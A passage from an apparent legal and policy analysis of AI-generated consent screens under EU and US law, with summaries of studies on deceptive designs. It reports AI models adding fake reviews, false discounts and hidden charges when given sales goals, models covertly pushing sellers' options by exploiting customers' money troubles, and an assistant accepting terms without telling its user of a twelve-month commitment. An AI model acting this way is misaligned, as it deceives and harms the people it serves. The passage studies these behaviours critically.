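The ePrivacy Directive also requires a company to get consent before it stores information on a user's phone or computer or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has requested. The rule covers cookies and other data that an app reads from the phone, which might include the user's location or a record of the offers she lingered over. A model could use this data to tailor a consent screen. Tailoring a sales page is hard to describe as a service she requested, so the gym may need her consent to read the data before it can compose the consent screen.

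The European Commission has made two proposals to change the cookie rules. In November 2025 it proposed moving the rules for personal data into the GDPR. Sites would have to let users refuse with a single click and, after a refusal, wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. The second proposal, published on 11 November 2026 alongside the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), is a directive that would amend the ePrivacy Directive. Such proposals are not binding until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt them.

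Neither proposal justifies relaxing a consent screen now. The 2025 proposal kept the GDPR's definition of consent. The ePrivacy Directive borrows that definition, so amending the directive alone would not change it. But the six-month pause would affect models that generate consent screens, because a request for the same permission, reworded every week, is still a repeat request for the same purpose.

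### The label on the payment button

EU law has a rule on payment with no close equivalent in American federal law. Under Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, an online trader must state the product's main features, the total price and the length of the commitment clearly and prominently, directly before the consumer orders. If she orders by pressing a button, the button must be labelled only with the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If the label does not comply, the contract does not bind her.

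In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a customer booked four double rooms at a German hotel through Booking.com. The last button was labelled "Buchung abschließen", or "complete booking". The customer never arrived, and the hotel demanded €2,240 in cancellation fees. A German court asked whether to consider the whole booking process or only the button, and the Court of Justice answered that only the words on the button count. It left the German court to decide whether "Buchung", in everyday German and in the mind of an average consumer, necessarily implies a duty to pay. If people also use the word for free reservations, the label is ambiguous.

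The rule also applies to free trials. In *Conny* (2024), a company offered to recover excess rent for tenants and charged a fee only under certain conditions. The court held that the company's order button still had to state the obligation to pay. The rule probably applies even more clearly to the gym's free month, since every customer who does nothing will have to pay.

| Label the model might write | Likely result | Reason |
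|---|---|---|
| "Order with obligation to pay" | Valid | It is the directive's own wording |
| "Buy now" | Very probably valid | Buying implies paying |
| "Start free month, then pay €30 a month" | Probably valid | It states the duty to pay, though "free" comes first |
| "Complete booking" | Depends on the language | People may also use the word for reservations that cost nothing |
| "Start my free month" | Very probably invalid | It mentions only the part that costs nothing |
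| "See if it suits me" | Invalid | It mentions neither an order nor a payment |

"Start my free month" was the better of the two labels under American contract law, but both it and "See if it suits me" fail under the EU rule. The gym could print the price in large type directly above the button and still lose, whereas a judge following *Edmundson* would consider the whole screen.

The result also depends on the language. A model that writes to each user in her own language may choose a Dutch word that implies payment but a Polish word that does not, so approval of a label does not necessarily extend to a correct translation of it.

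In *Conny*, the court added that a consumer may decide to keep a contract that does not bind her because the button was mislabelled. The customer can therefore hold the gym to the deal until it stops suiting her, then deny that she owes anything. If a generator mislabels one button in fifty, one customer in fifty has that choice. How much she would owe for classes she had already attended is less certain.

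The rule covers buttons and any "similar function", and the trader must always ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the duty to pay. If a chatbot asks "Shall I set you up?" and the consumer replies "sounds good", the trader has probably not obtained that acknowledgement. A typed "yes" to "Do you want to order this membership and pay €30 a month after the free month?" would probably be enough.

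EU law also gives most people who buy online fourteen days to withdraw. In *Sofatutor* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a consumer who takes a free trial normally gets this right once, at the start. But if the trader did not clearly tell her at the start that the trial would become a paid subscription, she gets another withdrawal period when it does. The gym's small grey "then €30/mo" might well be unclear enough to give customers that second period. Since 19 June 2026, traders have also had to display a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or an equally clear phrase, throughout the withdrawal period. A model should not improvise the wording of this label or the payment label.

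### The existing bans on manipulative design

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the closest European counterpart to section 5 of the FTC Act. It covers all traders, including those outside the EU that target its consumers, and it applies before, during and after a sale. It prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. A breach does not automatically cancel the contract, but since 2022 member states have had to give harmed consumers access to remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract.

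The average-consumer test is hard to apply to a personal screen. If a practice targets a particular group, the directive refers to the average member of that group. When a screen is composed for one customer, that group might contain only her, and it is unclear whether a court would then ask how she read the screen or how an ordinary gym customer would have read it.

Regulators may also struggle to find the offending screens. Leiser and Santos (2024), in *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, analysed about 118 decisions by European regulators and found that the decisions concentrated on what anybody can see in an interface. They conclude that the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and the 2005 directive deal adequately with visible tricks, such as nagging or pre-ticked boxes, and with subtler ones that an expert can find. They think these laws fall short against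 what they call the "darkest" patterns, which lie in the underlying system and include machine-learning systems that can give different results for identical inputs.

A generated consent screen fits that description only partly. The customer can see her own page, but not why she got it or how many others got the same one. If her page has no "No" button, a regulator can use a screenshot to challenge it under existing law. But an inspector who opens the gym's app gets a page composed for the inspector, which may have no such defect.

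### Platforms and the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because it considered the site's blue checkmarks for paying users deceptive. Online platforms that deploy AI storefronts or virtual sales agents may come under Article 25, according to Bird & Bird's *Retail & Consumer*.

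Article 25 has two large gaps. First, it applies only to online platforms, which store users' information and distribute it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. The gym's own app is not an online platform, and the Act exempts small companies that do run one. Search engines are a separate category in the Act, so Article 25 probably does not cover the pages that Google's AI Mode composes. A chatbot's answer to one person is also hard to describe as distribution to the public.

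Second, the article excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers. A marketplace's request for location data falls under the GDPR, and its subscription page falls under the directive. Together, these exclusions leave most consent screens that ask a consumer for data or money outside the article's scope.

### The AI Act's threshold of harm

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that applies because the system is an AI. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI, but a regulator has to establish four things:

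1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

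Article 5(1)(b) also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm. Fines for breaching either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The gym might meet the first three conditions even if nobody planned it, because the text refers to the aim "or" the effect, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques during training. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because a few unwanted payments of €30 are not significant harm for most people. A regulator could add up the losses of all the affected customers, since harm to a group counts, but no court has tested that reading. The case would be much stronger against a lender whose model detects that someone is desperate for money and composes a reassuring consent screen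 for a ruinous loan.

According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, both bans may be relevant to the design of AI agents. For ordinary consumer chatbots, Goodwin's *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play* describes the AI Act's duties as minimal unless the tool is explicitly manipulative. A company can therefore comply with the Act and still have a payment button that doesn't legally bind anyone.

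### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close the gap that Article 25 leaves for businesses like the gym. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it, and they can change or remove any part. The Commission says the Act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and turn its substance into a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 EU countries. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* that the Commission justifies the Act on the grounds that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contain manipulative tactics, which cost consumers an estimated €10.3 billion a year.

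Article 10(1) would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces "in a manner that is likely ...", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would apply to every trader with an online interface. The word "likely" would help a regulator dealing with generated screens. The regulator could sample the generator's output and argue that a system that regularly hides the price is likely to deceive, without having to find customers whom the gym had misled.

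The Act would also blacklist ten deceptive designs as unfair in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) describes three more: creating an impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Amazon's old link "No thanks, I do not want fast, FREE delivery" comes close to presenting refusal as the wrong choice. A model with a sign-up target could easily produce similar wording, since the web it learned from is full of it. However, a reviewer can check screens against a list of ten designs much more easily than against a general ban on manipulation.

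These rules are in Chapter III of the proposal. Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of that chapter would automatically be an unfair practice, so a regulator would not have to show separately that the practice would have changed an average consumer's decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, summarise Article 29, the anti-circumvention rule, as an outright ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with Chapter III. On that summary, Article 29 could apply if the gym's engineers provide every choice the Act requires but the model surrounds one of them with alarming warnings, even though the choice is still on the page.

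In large cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A gym with branches in one country would deal with its national authority instead. For cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or €2 million if turnover is unknown.

The rules would apply twelve months after the Act enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as a short time for redesigning interfaces across the consumer internet. In 2025, before the proposal came out, Goodwin thought the Act could enter into force by late 2027. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of German experts' reactions, cites a timetable under which the Act would apply in full no later than 2030.

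### Free trials and AI agents under the proposal

The rule on free trials would change the gym's business more than the design rules would. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose comments appear in *Digitalregeln*, explains that consumers would receive a reminder when a free trial ends and would enter a paid contract only if they expressly confirmed it at that point. The gym would need a second consent screen after the free month and could no longer charge customers who didn't respond. Busch regrets that the rule covers only trials that cost nothing. It would not apply to a trial for a symbolic €1 or to offers like JustAnswer's.

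Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that Articles 26 and 27 deal with AI agents under the term "automated systems", meaning software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. Article 26 would bind traders that offer such systems to consumers. It would cover a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops, but not financial services.

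The consumer would have to choose one of three settings when she first uses the agent. She could confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria she sets (such as a maximum price), or let the agent buy without asking. She could change this choice at any time. Dolejš adds that the trader would have to confirm her choice on a durable medium, such as an email. Before asking her to confirm a contract, the agent would have to present key information, including the price and the seller's identity.

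If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and obtain her confirmation, even if she chose never to be asked. It is unclear how this would apply to a shop's own assistant, which has an interest in every sale the shop makes. A literal reading might require such an assistant to ask every time. Article 27 would ease some information duties when both sides of a transaction are automated.

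Software that only composes the gym's checkout page would probably fall outside Article 26, because the customer presses the button herself and the software does not conclude the contract for her. Article 10 would apply to the checkout page. If the gym's booking assistant buys class packages on her behalf and writes its own confirmation messages, both articles would probably apply.

### Objections to the proposal

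Sibony and colleagues welcome much of the draft but call its title a misnomer, since it would govern unfair practices offline as well as online. They also approve of letting the Commission update the blacklist without new legislation, but think the power is too narrow because it covers only digital practices. That is probably enough for generated screens, since any new tricks would be digital. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises a legal doubt about the power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, and an outright ban might be one of them. Sibony and colleagues defer the question of whether the draft protects consumers well enough against AI agents and personalised prices.

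Domínguez de Olazábal notes that it is also unclear how the Act would fit with the Digital Services Act. According to *Digitalregeln*, the Digital Services Act would take precedence over the new Act where the two overlap. But the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already takes precedence over Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, and the Commission proposes replacing references to that directive with references to the new Act. For a marketplace's generated screen, each law could therefore give precedence to the other. Busch's first impression, however, is that the new rules fit well into the existing framework.

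Other critics want the law to rely less on the individual screen. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026), published in May, before the proposal, argued that a trader who exploits "digital asymmetry" or "digital vulnerability" should be held to have breached the duty of professional diligence. Under this standard, the gym could be at fault for using a customer's hesitation against her even if no sentence on her screen was manipulative by itself.

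The draft extends the definition of a vulnerable consumer beyond age and disability, to any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make somebody vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the draft, pointing out that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness may change how a person responds to a sales pitch, and that companies can detect such states and adapt to them. A model might detect that a customer is browsing at two in the morning and show her a shorter, softer page. Ordinary tiredness is probably not grave enough to make her vulnerable under the draft's definition.

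## Measuring how generated screens steer people

Whether consent is valid often depends on what a reasonable user would have noticed or understood. Judges mostly work that out from screenshots, but researchers have begun to collect other evidence. Some count the deceptive designs in screens that AI models produce. Others test how deceptive designs change people's choices, usually with screens that people designed. Few studies do both, so anyone who argues that generated screens undermine consent has to combine both kinds of results.

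### Counting deceptive designs

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of deceptive designs in AI-generated interfaces. The researchers asked four AI models to write the code for 15 types of online shop component, including search panels, shopping carts and forms for joining or cancelling a membership. Each model wrote every component six times under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 1,080 components. Four people with a background in interaction design then checked them against a published catalogue of deceptive designs. The researchers counted a design only if at least two of these reviewers found it in the same component.

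The coders found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the components and two or more in 30.6%. The rate depended heavily on the component:

| Component | Share with at least one deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Banner with current deals | 100% |
| Membership sign-up | 95.8% |
| Membership cancellation | 81.9% |
| Account creation | 81.9% |
| Order tracking | 6.9% |
| Search panel | 5.6% |

The components closest to a consent screen were among the worst. About two-thirds of the sign-up forms asked for details such as an email address without a privacy policy explaining how the shop would use them. Some forms appeared over the page with no close button, so shoppers had to join or leave the site. Many cancellation screens emphasized the benefits the member would lose, and the most extreme offered only to pause the membership.

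Nearly two-thirds of all the deceptive designs were what the catalogue calls interface interference, which means using a screen's appearance to push people towards one choice. Human designers seem to prefer other tactics, since over 90% of the deceptive designs in an earlier crawl of 11,000 shopping sites relied on social pressure or urgency, such as low-stock messages. But that crawl searched the text of the pages, so it would have missed a suggestive colour or an absent "No" button. The comparison therefore does not establish that models design worse screens than people do.

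### The effect of a business goal

The models put deceptive designs in 52.5% of components when they had no instruction about whose interests to serve. When Chen and colleagues gave them nine business goals, such as maximising sales and minimising abandoned shopping carts, the share rose to 68.3%, even though none of the goals mentioned misleading anyone. Instructions to serve the user's interests lowered the share only from 52.5% to 46.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

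The instructions meant to serve users' interests were about usability, namely clear feedback, efficient tasks and highly visible functions. A model can follow all of them and still steer the customer. For example, some models justified loud colours on a sales banner as good visibility.

In a second study, the researchers tried three other instructions on two of the models and six of the components:

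| Instruction to the model | Share with at least one deceptive design |
|---|---|
| None about interests | 54.2% |
| Follow usability principles | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 48.6% |
| Avoid six described kinds of deception | 45.8% |
| Respect twelve human values, including privacy and informed consent | 38.9% |

The instruction based on human values reduced the share of faulty components the most, to 15.3 percentage points below the baseline, but the differences in this table were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). All of the improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 22 faulty components out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17. A business that adds a paragraph about respecting users to its model's instructions may therefore get much better screens or no change, and it cannot tell which without checking.

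### Ordinary requests, and designers who did not object

*Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2025) had already found that business goals have this effect. The researchers asked 20 people to use ChatGPT to build a page for a fictional shoe shop, either a product page or a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Fourteen of the first drafts contained no deceptive design. The participants then asked twice, in neutral language, for changes that would sell more shoes or win more subscribers. The researchers excluded anyone who requested a particular design feature, so the methods came from the model.

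All 20 final pages contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT had added false discounts, invented customer reviews and limited-time offers. Four pages had a disguised sign-up, which is a pre-ticked box hidden in a longer process. Under *Planet49*, a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to the use of data. ChatGPT did not warn participants about any of the designs, and only four expressed concern when the researchers asked them about the results.

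Most of those participants were not professional designers, but professionals may not do much better. In *When Designers Meet GenAI*, Ye, Hu and colleagues had 17 professional designers in the United States use an AI design tool for tasks such as cookie banners and account deletion. Fewer than a quarter had heard of dark patterns. Most failed to spot them in the generated screens even after the researchers had explained the idea, and many thought the designs were good for both users and the business. The researchers also ran the designers' prompts through three popular generators. All three produced deceptive designs, and none had a built-in safeguard. These results suggest that a company could miss deceptive designs if it relies on a designer's glance at a sample of screens.

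Chen and colleagues tested four models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. No published audit appears to have repeated the count on 2026 models. Lin proposes an audit of 600 designs in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* but has so far published only the plan. The 55.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would produce. The effect of a business goal is more likely to hold for current models, because two studies with different methods found it and recent tests of AI sales assistants are consistent with it.

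### What a coded screen proves about consent

The coders judged how the 1,080 components might affect people. No shopper used any of them, so the study did not test whether the designs misled anyone.

Some of their categories are also unlikely to matter to a court. The most common design, found 226 times, was the use of colour to encourage action. They relied partly on the models' own explanations, for instance that a red button would create urgency. Shoppers never see these explanations, and a model asked to justify a red button may give a marketing reason for an ordinary choice. On the other hand, the components contained no JavaScript, the code that runs countdowns and pop-ups, so the coders may have missed manipulative features that a working page would have included.

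For consent, the type of design fault matters more than the number of faults. A customer who presses a bright red button labelled "Join for $30 a month" has probably given valid consent to the charge, but one who presses a muted grey button on a page that leaves out the renewal has not, even though a coder might record only one fault there. A missing refusal option or an unexplained use of data is strong evidence against consent, because the legal test for consent covers both directly.

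The title of *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026) suggests that regulators care about the same distinction. The paper reports interviews with regulatory practitioners about software that scans screenshots for signs of possible deceptive design. If the software finds one, someone still has to decide whether the screen broke a rule.

### How much deceptive designs change behaviour

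The best-known experiments predate generated screens. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered a large sample of American adults a dubious data protection plan. About 11% accepted when the screen gave a plain choice. A mild version labelled the accept button "recommended" and made people go through "Other options" to refuse, and about 26% accepted. An aggressive version also made people who refused sit through pages about identity theft, and about 42% accepted.

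The aggressive version provoked a backlash but the mild one mostly did not, so a business that watches for complaints might miss the mild one, which is easier to sustain. Once the screen used deceptive designs, the price of the plan stopped affecting how many people took it. This bears directly on consent to a charge, because people who respond the same way to a high price and a low one may not have taken in the price at all.

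In a second experiment, the two researchers compared individual tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal difficult worked best. Loaded language worked moderately well, and messages telling people to act now had no effect on purchases. The red buttons so common in Chen and colleagues' data on generated screens may therefore do little harm, but the second most common fault in the same category was missing information, which is among the tactics that worked best.

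Later experiments broadly support the finding, though none used the same design. Sin, Harris and colleagues found in *Dark patterns in online shopping* that every deceptive design they tested made people more inclined to buy on impulse, though the purchase was hypothetical. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* reports strong evidence that all groups are susceptible and only weak evidence that income, education or age makes much difference. By contrast, Luguri and Strahilevitz had found less educated people more susceptible to the mild designs. If the later result is right, a seller cannot assume that its educated customers understood a misleading screen.

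The clearest example of people clicking without understanding comes from *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (2021, not the study by Sin and colleagues with the same main title). In its mock shop, more than 11% of participants bought an extra product by accident. The shop's records would show the same completed purchase for them as for customers who wanted the product.

### Adapting the pitch to one person

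A model can also adapt a screen to the person looking at it. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues tried a simple form of this with 7,430 people in six EU countries. They asked each person how much data protection was worth to them, then offered a choice of two entertainment packages, the cheaper of which sold the person's data to third parties. The discount was always smaller than the value the person had put on data protection, so anyone who took the cheaper package contradicted their own stated preference.

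On a plain screen, 38% of people did so anyway, compared with 47% on the deceptive screens. Hiding the data term behind three dots had the largest effect, 12 points. An emotional sales message added 6 points. Combined with a picture matched to the viewer's gender and personality, the message had an effect of about 10 points, but the extra 4 points could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against personalisation in general, because the researchers changed only one stock photograph. A model could change the price display, the argument and the button label for each viewer.

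Conversation seems to have a much larger effect. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
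| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intention | 40.7% |

When the chatbot listed the sponsored books first, people chose them more often than the 20% expected by chance, but not significantly more often than on the search page. The rate rose much more when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and labels did not significantly reduce that effect. Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias. This is a problem for rules that rely on disclosure, because a customer may read "Sponsored" and still treat the advice as impartial.

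Still, persuasion alone does not make consent invalid. Salvi and colleagues offered each participant a dollar in place of the chosen book, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as the others. When they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, only about 5 percentage points fewer wanted to keep theirs. These participants had known all along which book they would get. A gym customer who has not noticed the monthly charge doesn't know what they are agreeing to, even if the conversation was friendly.

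Newer models vary in how they respond to a seller's goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer service assistants. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline secretly instructed it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

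Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the seller's goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. Among the nine models with downloadable weights, the share of replies that pushed the seller's option rose from 13.9% to 54.1% when the instructions stated the goal openly. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed it, while the three Gemini models pushed it in about nine out of ten replies. The seller's choice of model may therefore matter as much as the instructions the seller gives it.

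Jiang and colleagues measured the assistants' replies, not what customers did next. Their paper cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful. It also cites a study of 10,101 people, which found that a model's tendency to manipulate does not reliably predict its success. A count of pushy replies therefore doesn't show how many customers were misled.

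People may also miss milder forms of pressure. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and obvious commercial motives, but they often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour.

### How software can engineer assent by itself

Letting software choose between consent screens by counting clicks is enough to engineer customers' consent, even if nobody instructs the model to mislead them. The model writes several versions, the software shows each to some visitors, and the version with the most acceptances replaces the others. The model then writes variations on the winner, and the process repeats.

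Online businesses have long run tests like these. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) describes large-scale experiments on how to keep people clicking and buying, and notes that companies keep much of what they learn private. A model can generate hundreds of versions for such tests without anyone reviewing them first.

Suppose the gym's software tests three screens, each on 1,000 visitors. All three offer a free month followed by $30 a month. The numbers are invented.

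| Screen | Accepted | Accepted and knew about the $30 | Accepted and did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: button labelled "Free for a month, then $30 a month" | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| B: button labelled "Start my free month", price in small type above | 180 | 99 | 81 |
| C: button labelled "See if it suits me", price behind a "Details" link | 240 | 60 | 180 |

The software uses only the "Accepted" column, so it keeps screen C. The manager sees on a chart that the gym's sign-ups have doubled compared with screen A. But the number of customers who knew about the charge has fallen from 108 to 60, and the number who did not has risen from 12 to 180, so only a quarter of screen C's new members have meaningfully agreed to the charge.

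Counting money instead of clicks would not solve the problem. If each of the 180 pays once before noticing, the gym collects $5,400 from people who never meant to pay. Measuring how long members stay is a little better, since people who notice an unwanted charge usually try to cancel. But a gym can also score well on that measure by making the charge hard to notice and the membership hard to leave.

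The software can steer people more effectively if it learns which screen works on which visitor. It might show screen A to careful readers and screen C to people who skim. Williams and colleagues, as summarised by Jiang and colleagues, found a similar effect in models trained on users' approval, which began to target the users who were easiest to manipulate.

The risk that testing for clicks will make a screen less clear is greatest when informed customers would refuse the offer, because an obscure screen then gets more sign-ups. If confused visitors tend to leave, the clearest version will get the most clicks. A higher acceptance rate can therefore come from a better explanation or a hidden price, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

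### Measuring understanding instead

To find out whether people consented to the charge, the gym would have to ask them. It could ask a random sample of new members, just after the click and before any payment, "What will you pay, and when?" An open question is better than a list of answers, because a list that includes "$30 a month" reveals the charge. With about 100 replies for each screen, the gym could estimate the share who understood to within roughly 10 percentage points.

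A study of generated consent screens would need to measure how many people misunderstand both the generated screen and a plain one, because some people will misunderstand any screen. It should also question visitors who declined, since a confusing page can lead someone to turn down a membership they would have wanted.

One customer's wrong answer would prove little in court, because the usual test is what a reasonable user would understand. But if three-quarters of customers do not know about a charge, it is hard to argue that a reasonable person would have understood it. Both sides in the Amazon case had evidence of this general kind. Neither the acceptance rate for a consent screen nor the rate at which people approve requests from their own AI assistants is evidence of what a reasonable person would understand.

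Members' later behaviour is a rougher check. The gym could count how many cancel or ask for a refund just after the first payment, and how many pay but never attend. But some of them may have understood the offer and later changed their minds.

Bogliacino and colleagues instead measured whether a screen leads people to choose against their own preferences. They argue that regulators should not condemn a design merely because it changes what people choose, since a design can also help people. In a second experiment, they assigned participants a value for data protection, so that the right choice was known in advance. Hiding the data term raised the share of bad choices from 36% to 79%. The researchers also tested two versions of a manipulative page that used emotive words and a coloured button. Bad choices rose by 18 percentage points when the page favoured the worse package and fell by 15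 points when it favoured the better one.

A test that only counted clicks would classify both versions as manipulation, whereas this one distinguishes the harmful page from the helpful one. But it doesn't measure whether people understand their choice. A page can push someone into the right choice without her understanding it, and data protection law requires informed consent, not just a good result. A gym that wanted strong evidence would need to measure both the result and the person's understanding.

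The first experiment also casts doubt on confirmation pages, a popular remedy. After some participants had chosen on a deceptive screen, the researchers showed them a summary of the selected package and asked them to confirm or change it. The rate of bad choices stayed at about 47%. Telling people that the seller had used their data to personalise the offer did not help significantly either. A confirmation page may still catch an accidental click, but sellers should not assume that it will correct choices made on a misleading screen.

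### When a generated screen is easier to understand

Models can also make consent texts clearer. In *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents* (Ali and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 simplified surgical consent forms from 15 academic medical centres. The average reading level dropped from first-year college to eighth grade (roughly age 13). Medical reviewers and a malpractice defence lawyer found that the simplified forms were still medically and legally sufficient.

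The reading levels came from formulas, not from patients' answers. Such formulas mostly give better scores to text with short words and sentences, so a model could improve a subscription page's score by deleting the renewal terms. The expert review guarded against such omissions in 15 forms, but nobody could review every screen that a model writes at the time of use.

Models can also put the customer's interests first. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini had instructions to sell an airline customer a seat selection but advised her not to pay for it because she was short of money. In the shop experiment by Chen and colleagues, the instruction to ensure informed consent led a model to label a product button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now". Models are less reliable at repairing existing screens. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, asked to make parts of websites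 less manipulative, removed the suspect code in 45% of cases and sometimes added new deceptive designs.

A generated screen should be compared with the screen the customer would otherwise have seen, which is often a link to terms she will not read. A generated screen could show her in her own language when the first payment is due, and explain how to cancel if she asks. The gym could test such a screen alongside the other three and keep it if more people could state the price afterwards, even if fewer signed up.

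## Judging consent when the user's own assistant asks for approval

An assistant can read a consent screen and press the button without its user seeing the page. Suppose a woman tells her assistant, "Find a gym near work and join if it costs under $35 a month." It replies, "This one is free for a month, then $30 a month. Shall I join?" She types "yes". The assistant opens the gym's checkout, ticks "I agree to the Terms of Use" and presses the button. It did not tell her that the terms require at least twelve paid months.

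Her "yes" and the assistant's click are separate acts. She said "yes" to a message her software wrote, and that answer covers joining at $30 a month, but hardly a commitment of $360. The gym sees only the click, which appears to accept everything in the terms. But she did not make the click herself, and she did not know about the twelve-month commitment.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

Section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) favours the gym. It allows two programs to form a contract without any person knowing what they did or checking the terms. That rule fits this case because the gym's checkout is itself a program. A program and a person can also form a contract, for instance when the person does something that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal. Massachusetts General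 Court's *Section 14* has the same wording, and other states' versions are similar.

According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, even if nobody intended this particular contract. Its example is a carmaker whose computer orders parts whenever stocks reach a set level. Somebody at the company decided on that rule, although nobody there decides on each order.

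The woman with the assistant is in a different position because she uses the program but did not write it. Proskauer points out that the comment assumes the programmer and the user want the same thing. A developer could make an assistant favour a shop that pays for referrals, even if its offer is poor value. The comment also assumes that a program does only what it was programmed to do. The drafters foresaw in 1999 that artificial intelligence might change this, and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

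The federal E-SIGN Act similarly says that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but it explicitly requires that the agent's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It leaves the hard question of when an action is attributable to other law. The federal rule may matter most in New York, which has not adopted the uniform act and whose own electronic signature statute does not mention electronic agents.

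Under Section 14, a contract can't be challenged on the ground that no human took part. Ordinary contract law still decides which terms are binding, and the section doesn't address an assistant that disregards its instructions. Proskauer imagines a user who asks her assistant for running shoes under $100, and it buys a pair from Britain for £250. If the assistant is simply her tool, the shop can probably hold her to the sale, since the shop had no way of knowing about her limit.

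She can also lose a right by using an assistant. The error rule in section 10 may let her undo an order if she enters the wrong quantity herself, but it probably does not help if her assistant makes the mistake, because it covers only errors by individuals. She would then have to rely on the general law of mistake and show, for example, that the shop had reason to know of the error.

### An instrument or an agent

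The law of agency governs people who make contracts on behalf of others. Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's current restatement of that law, argues in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* that it does not apply to AI assistants. Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that DeMott regards such software as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Agency requires two persons who both consent to the relationship. The agent owes the principal loyalty, acts under the principal's control and can be liable for losses, so it needs its own assets. Software has no legal capacity for any of this, however independently it operates.

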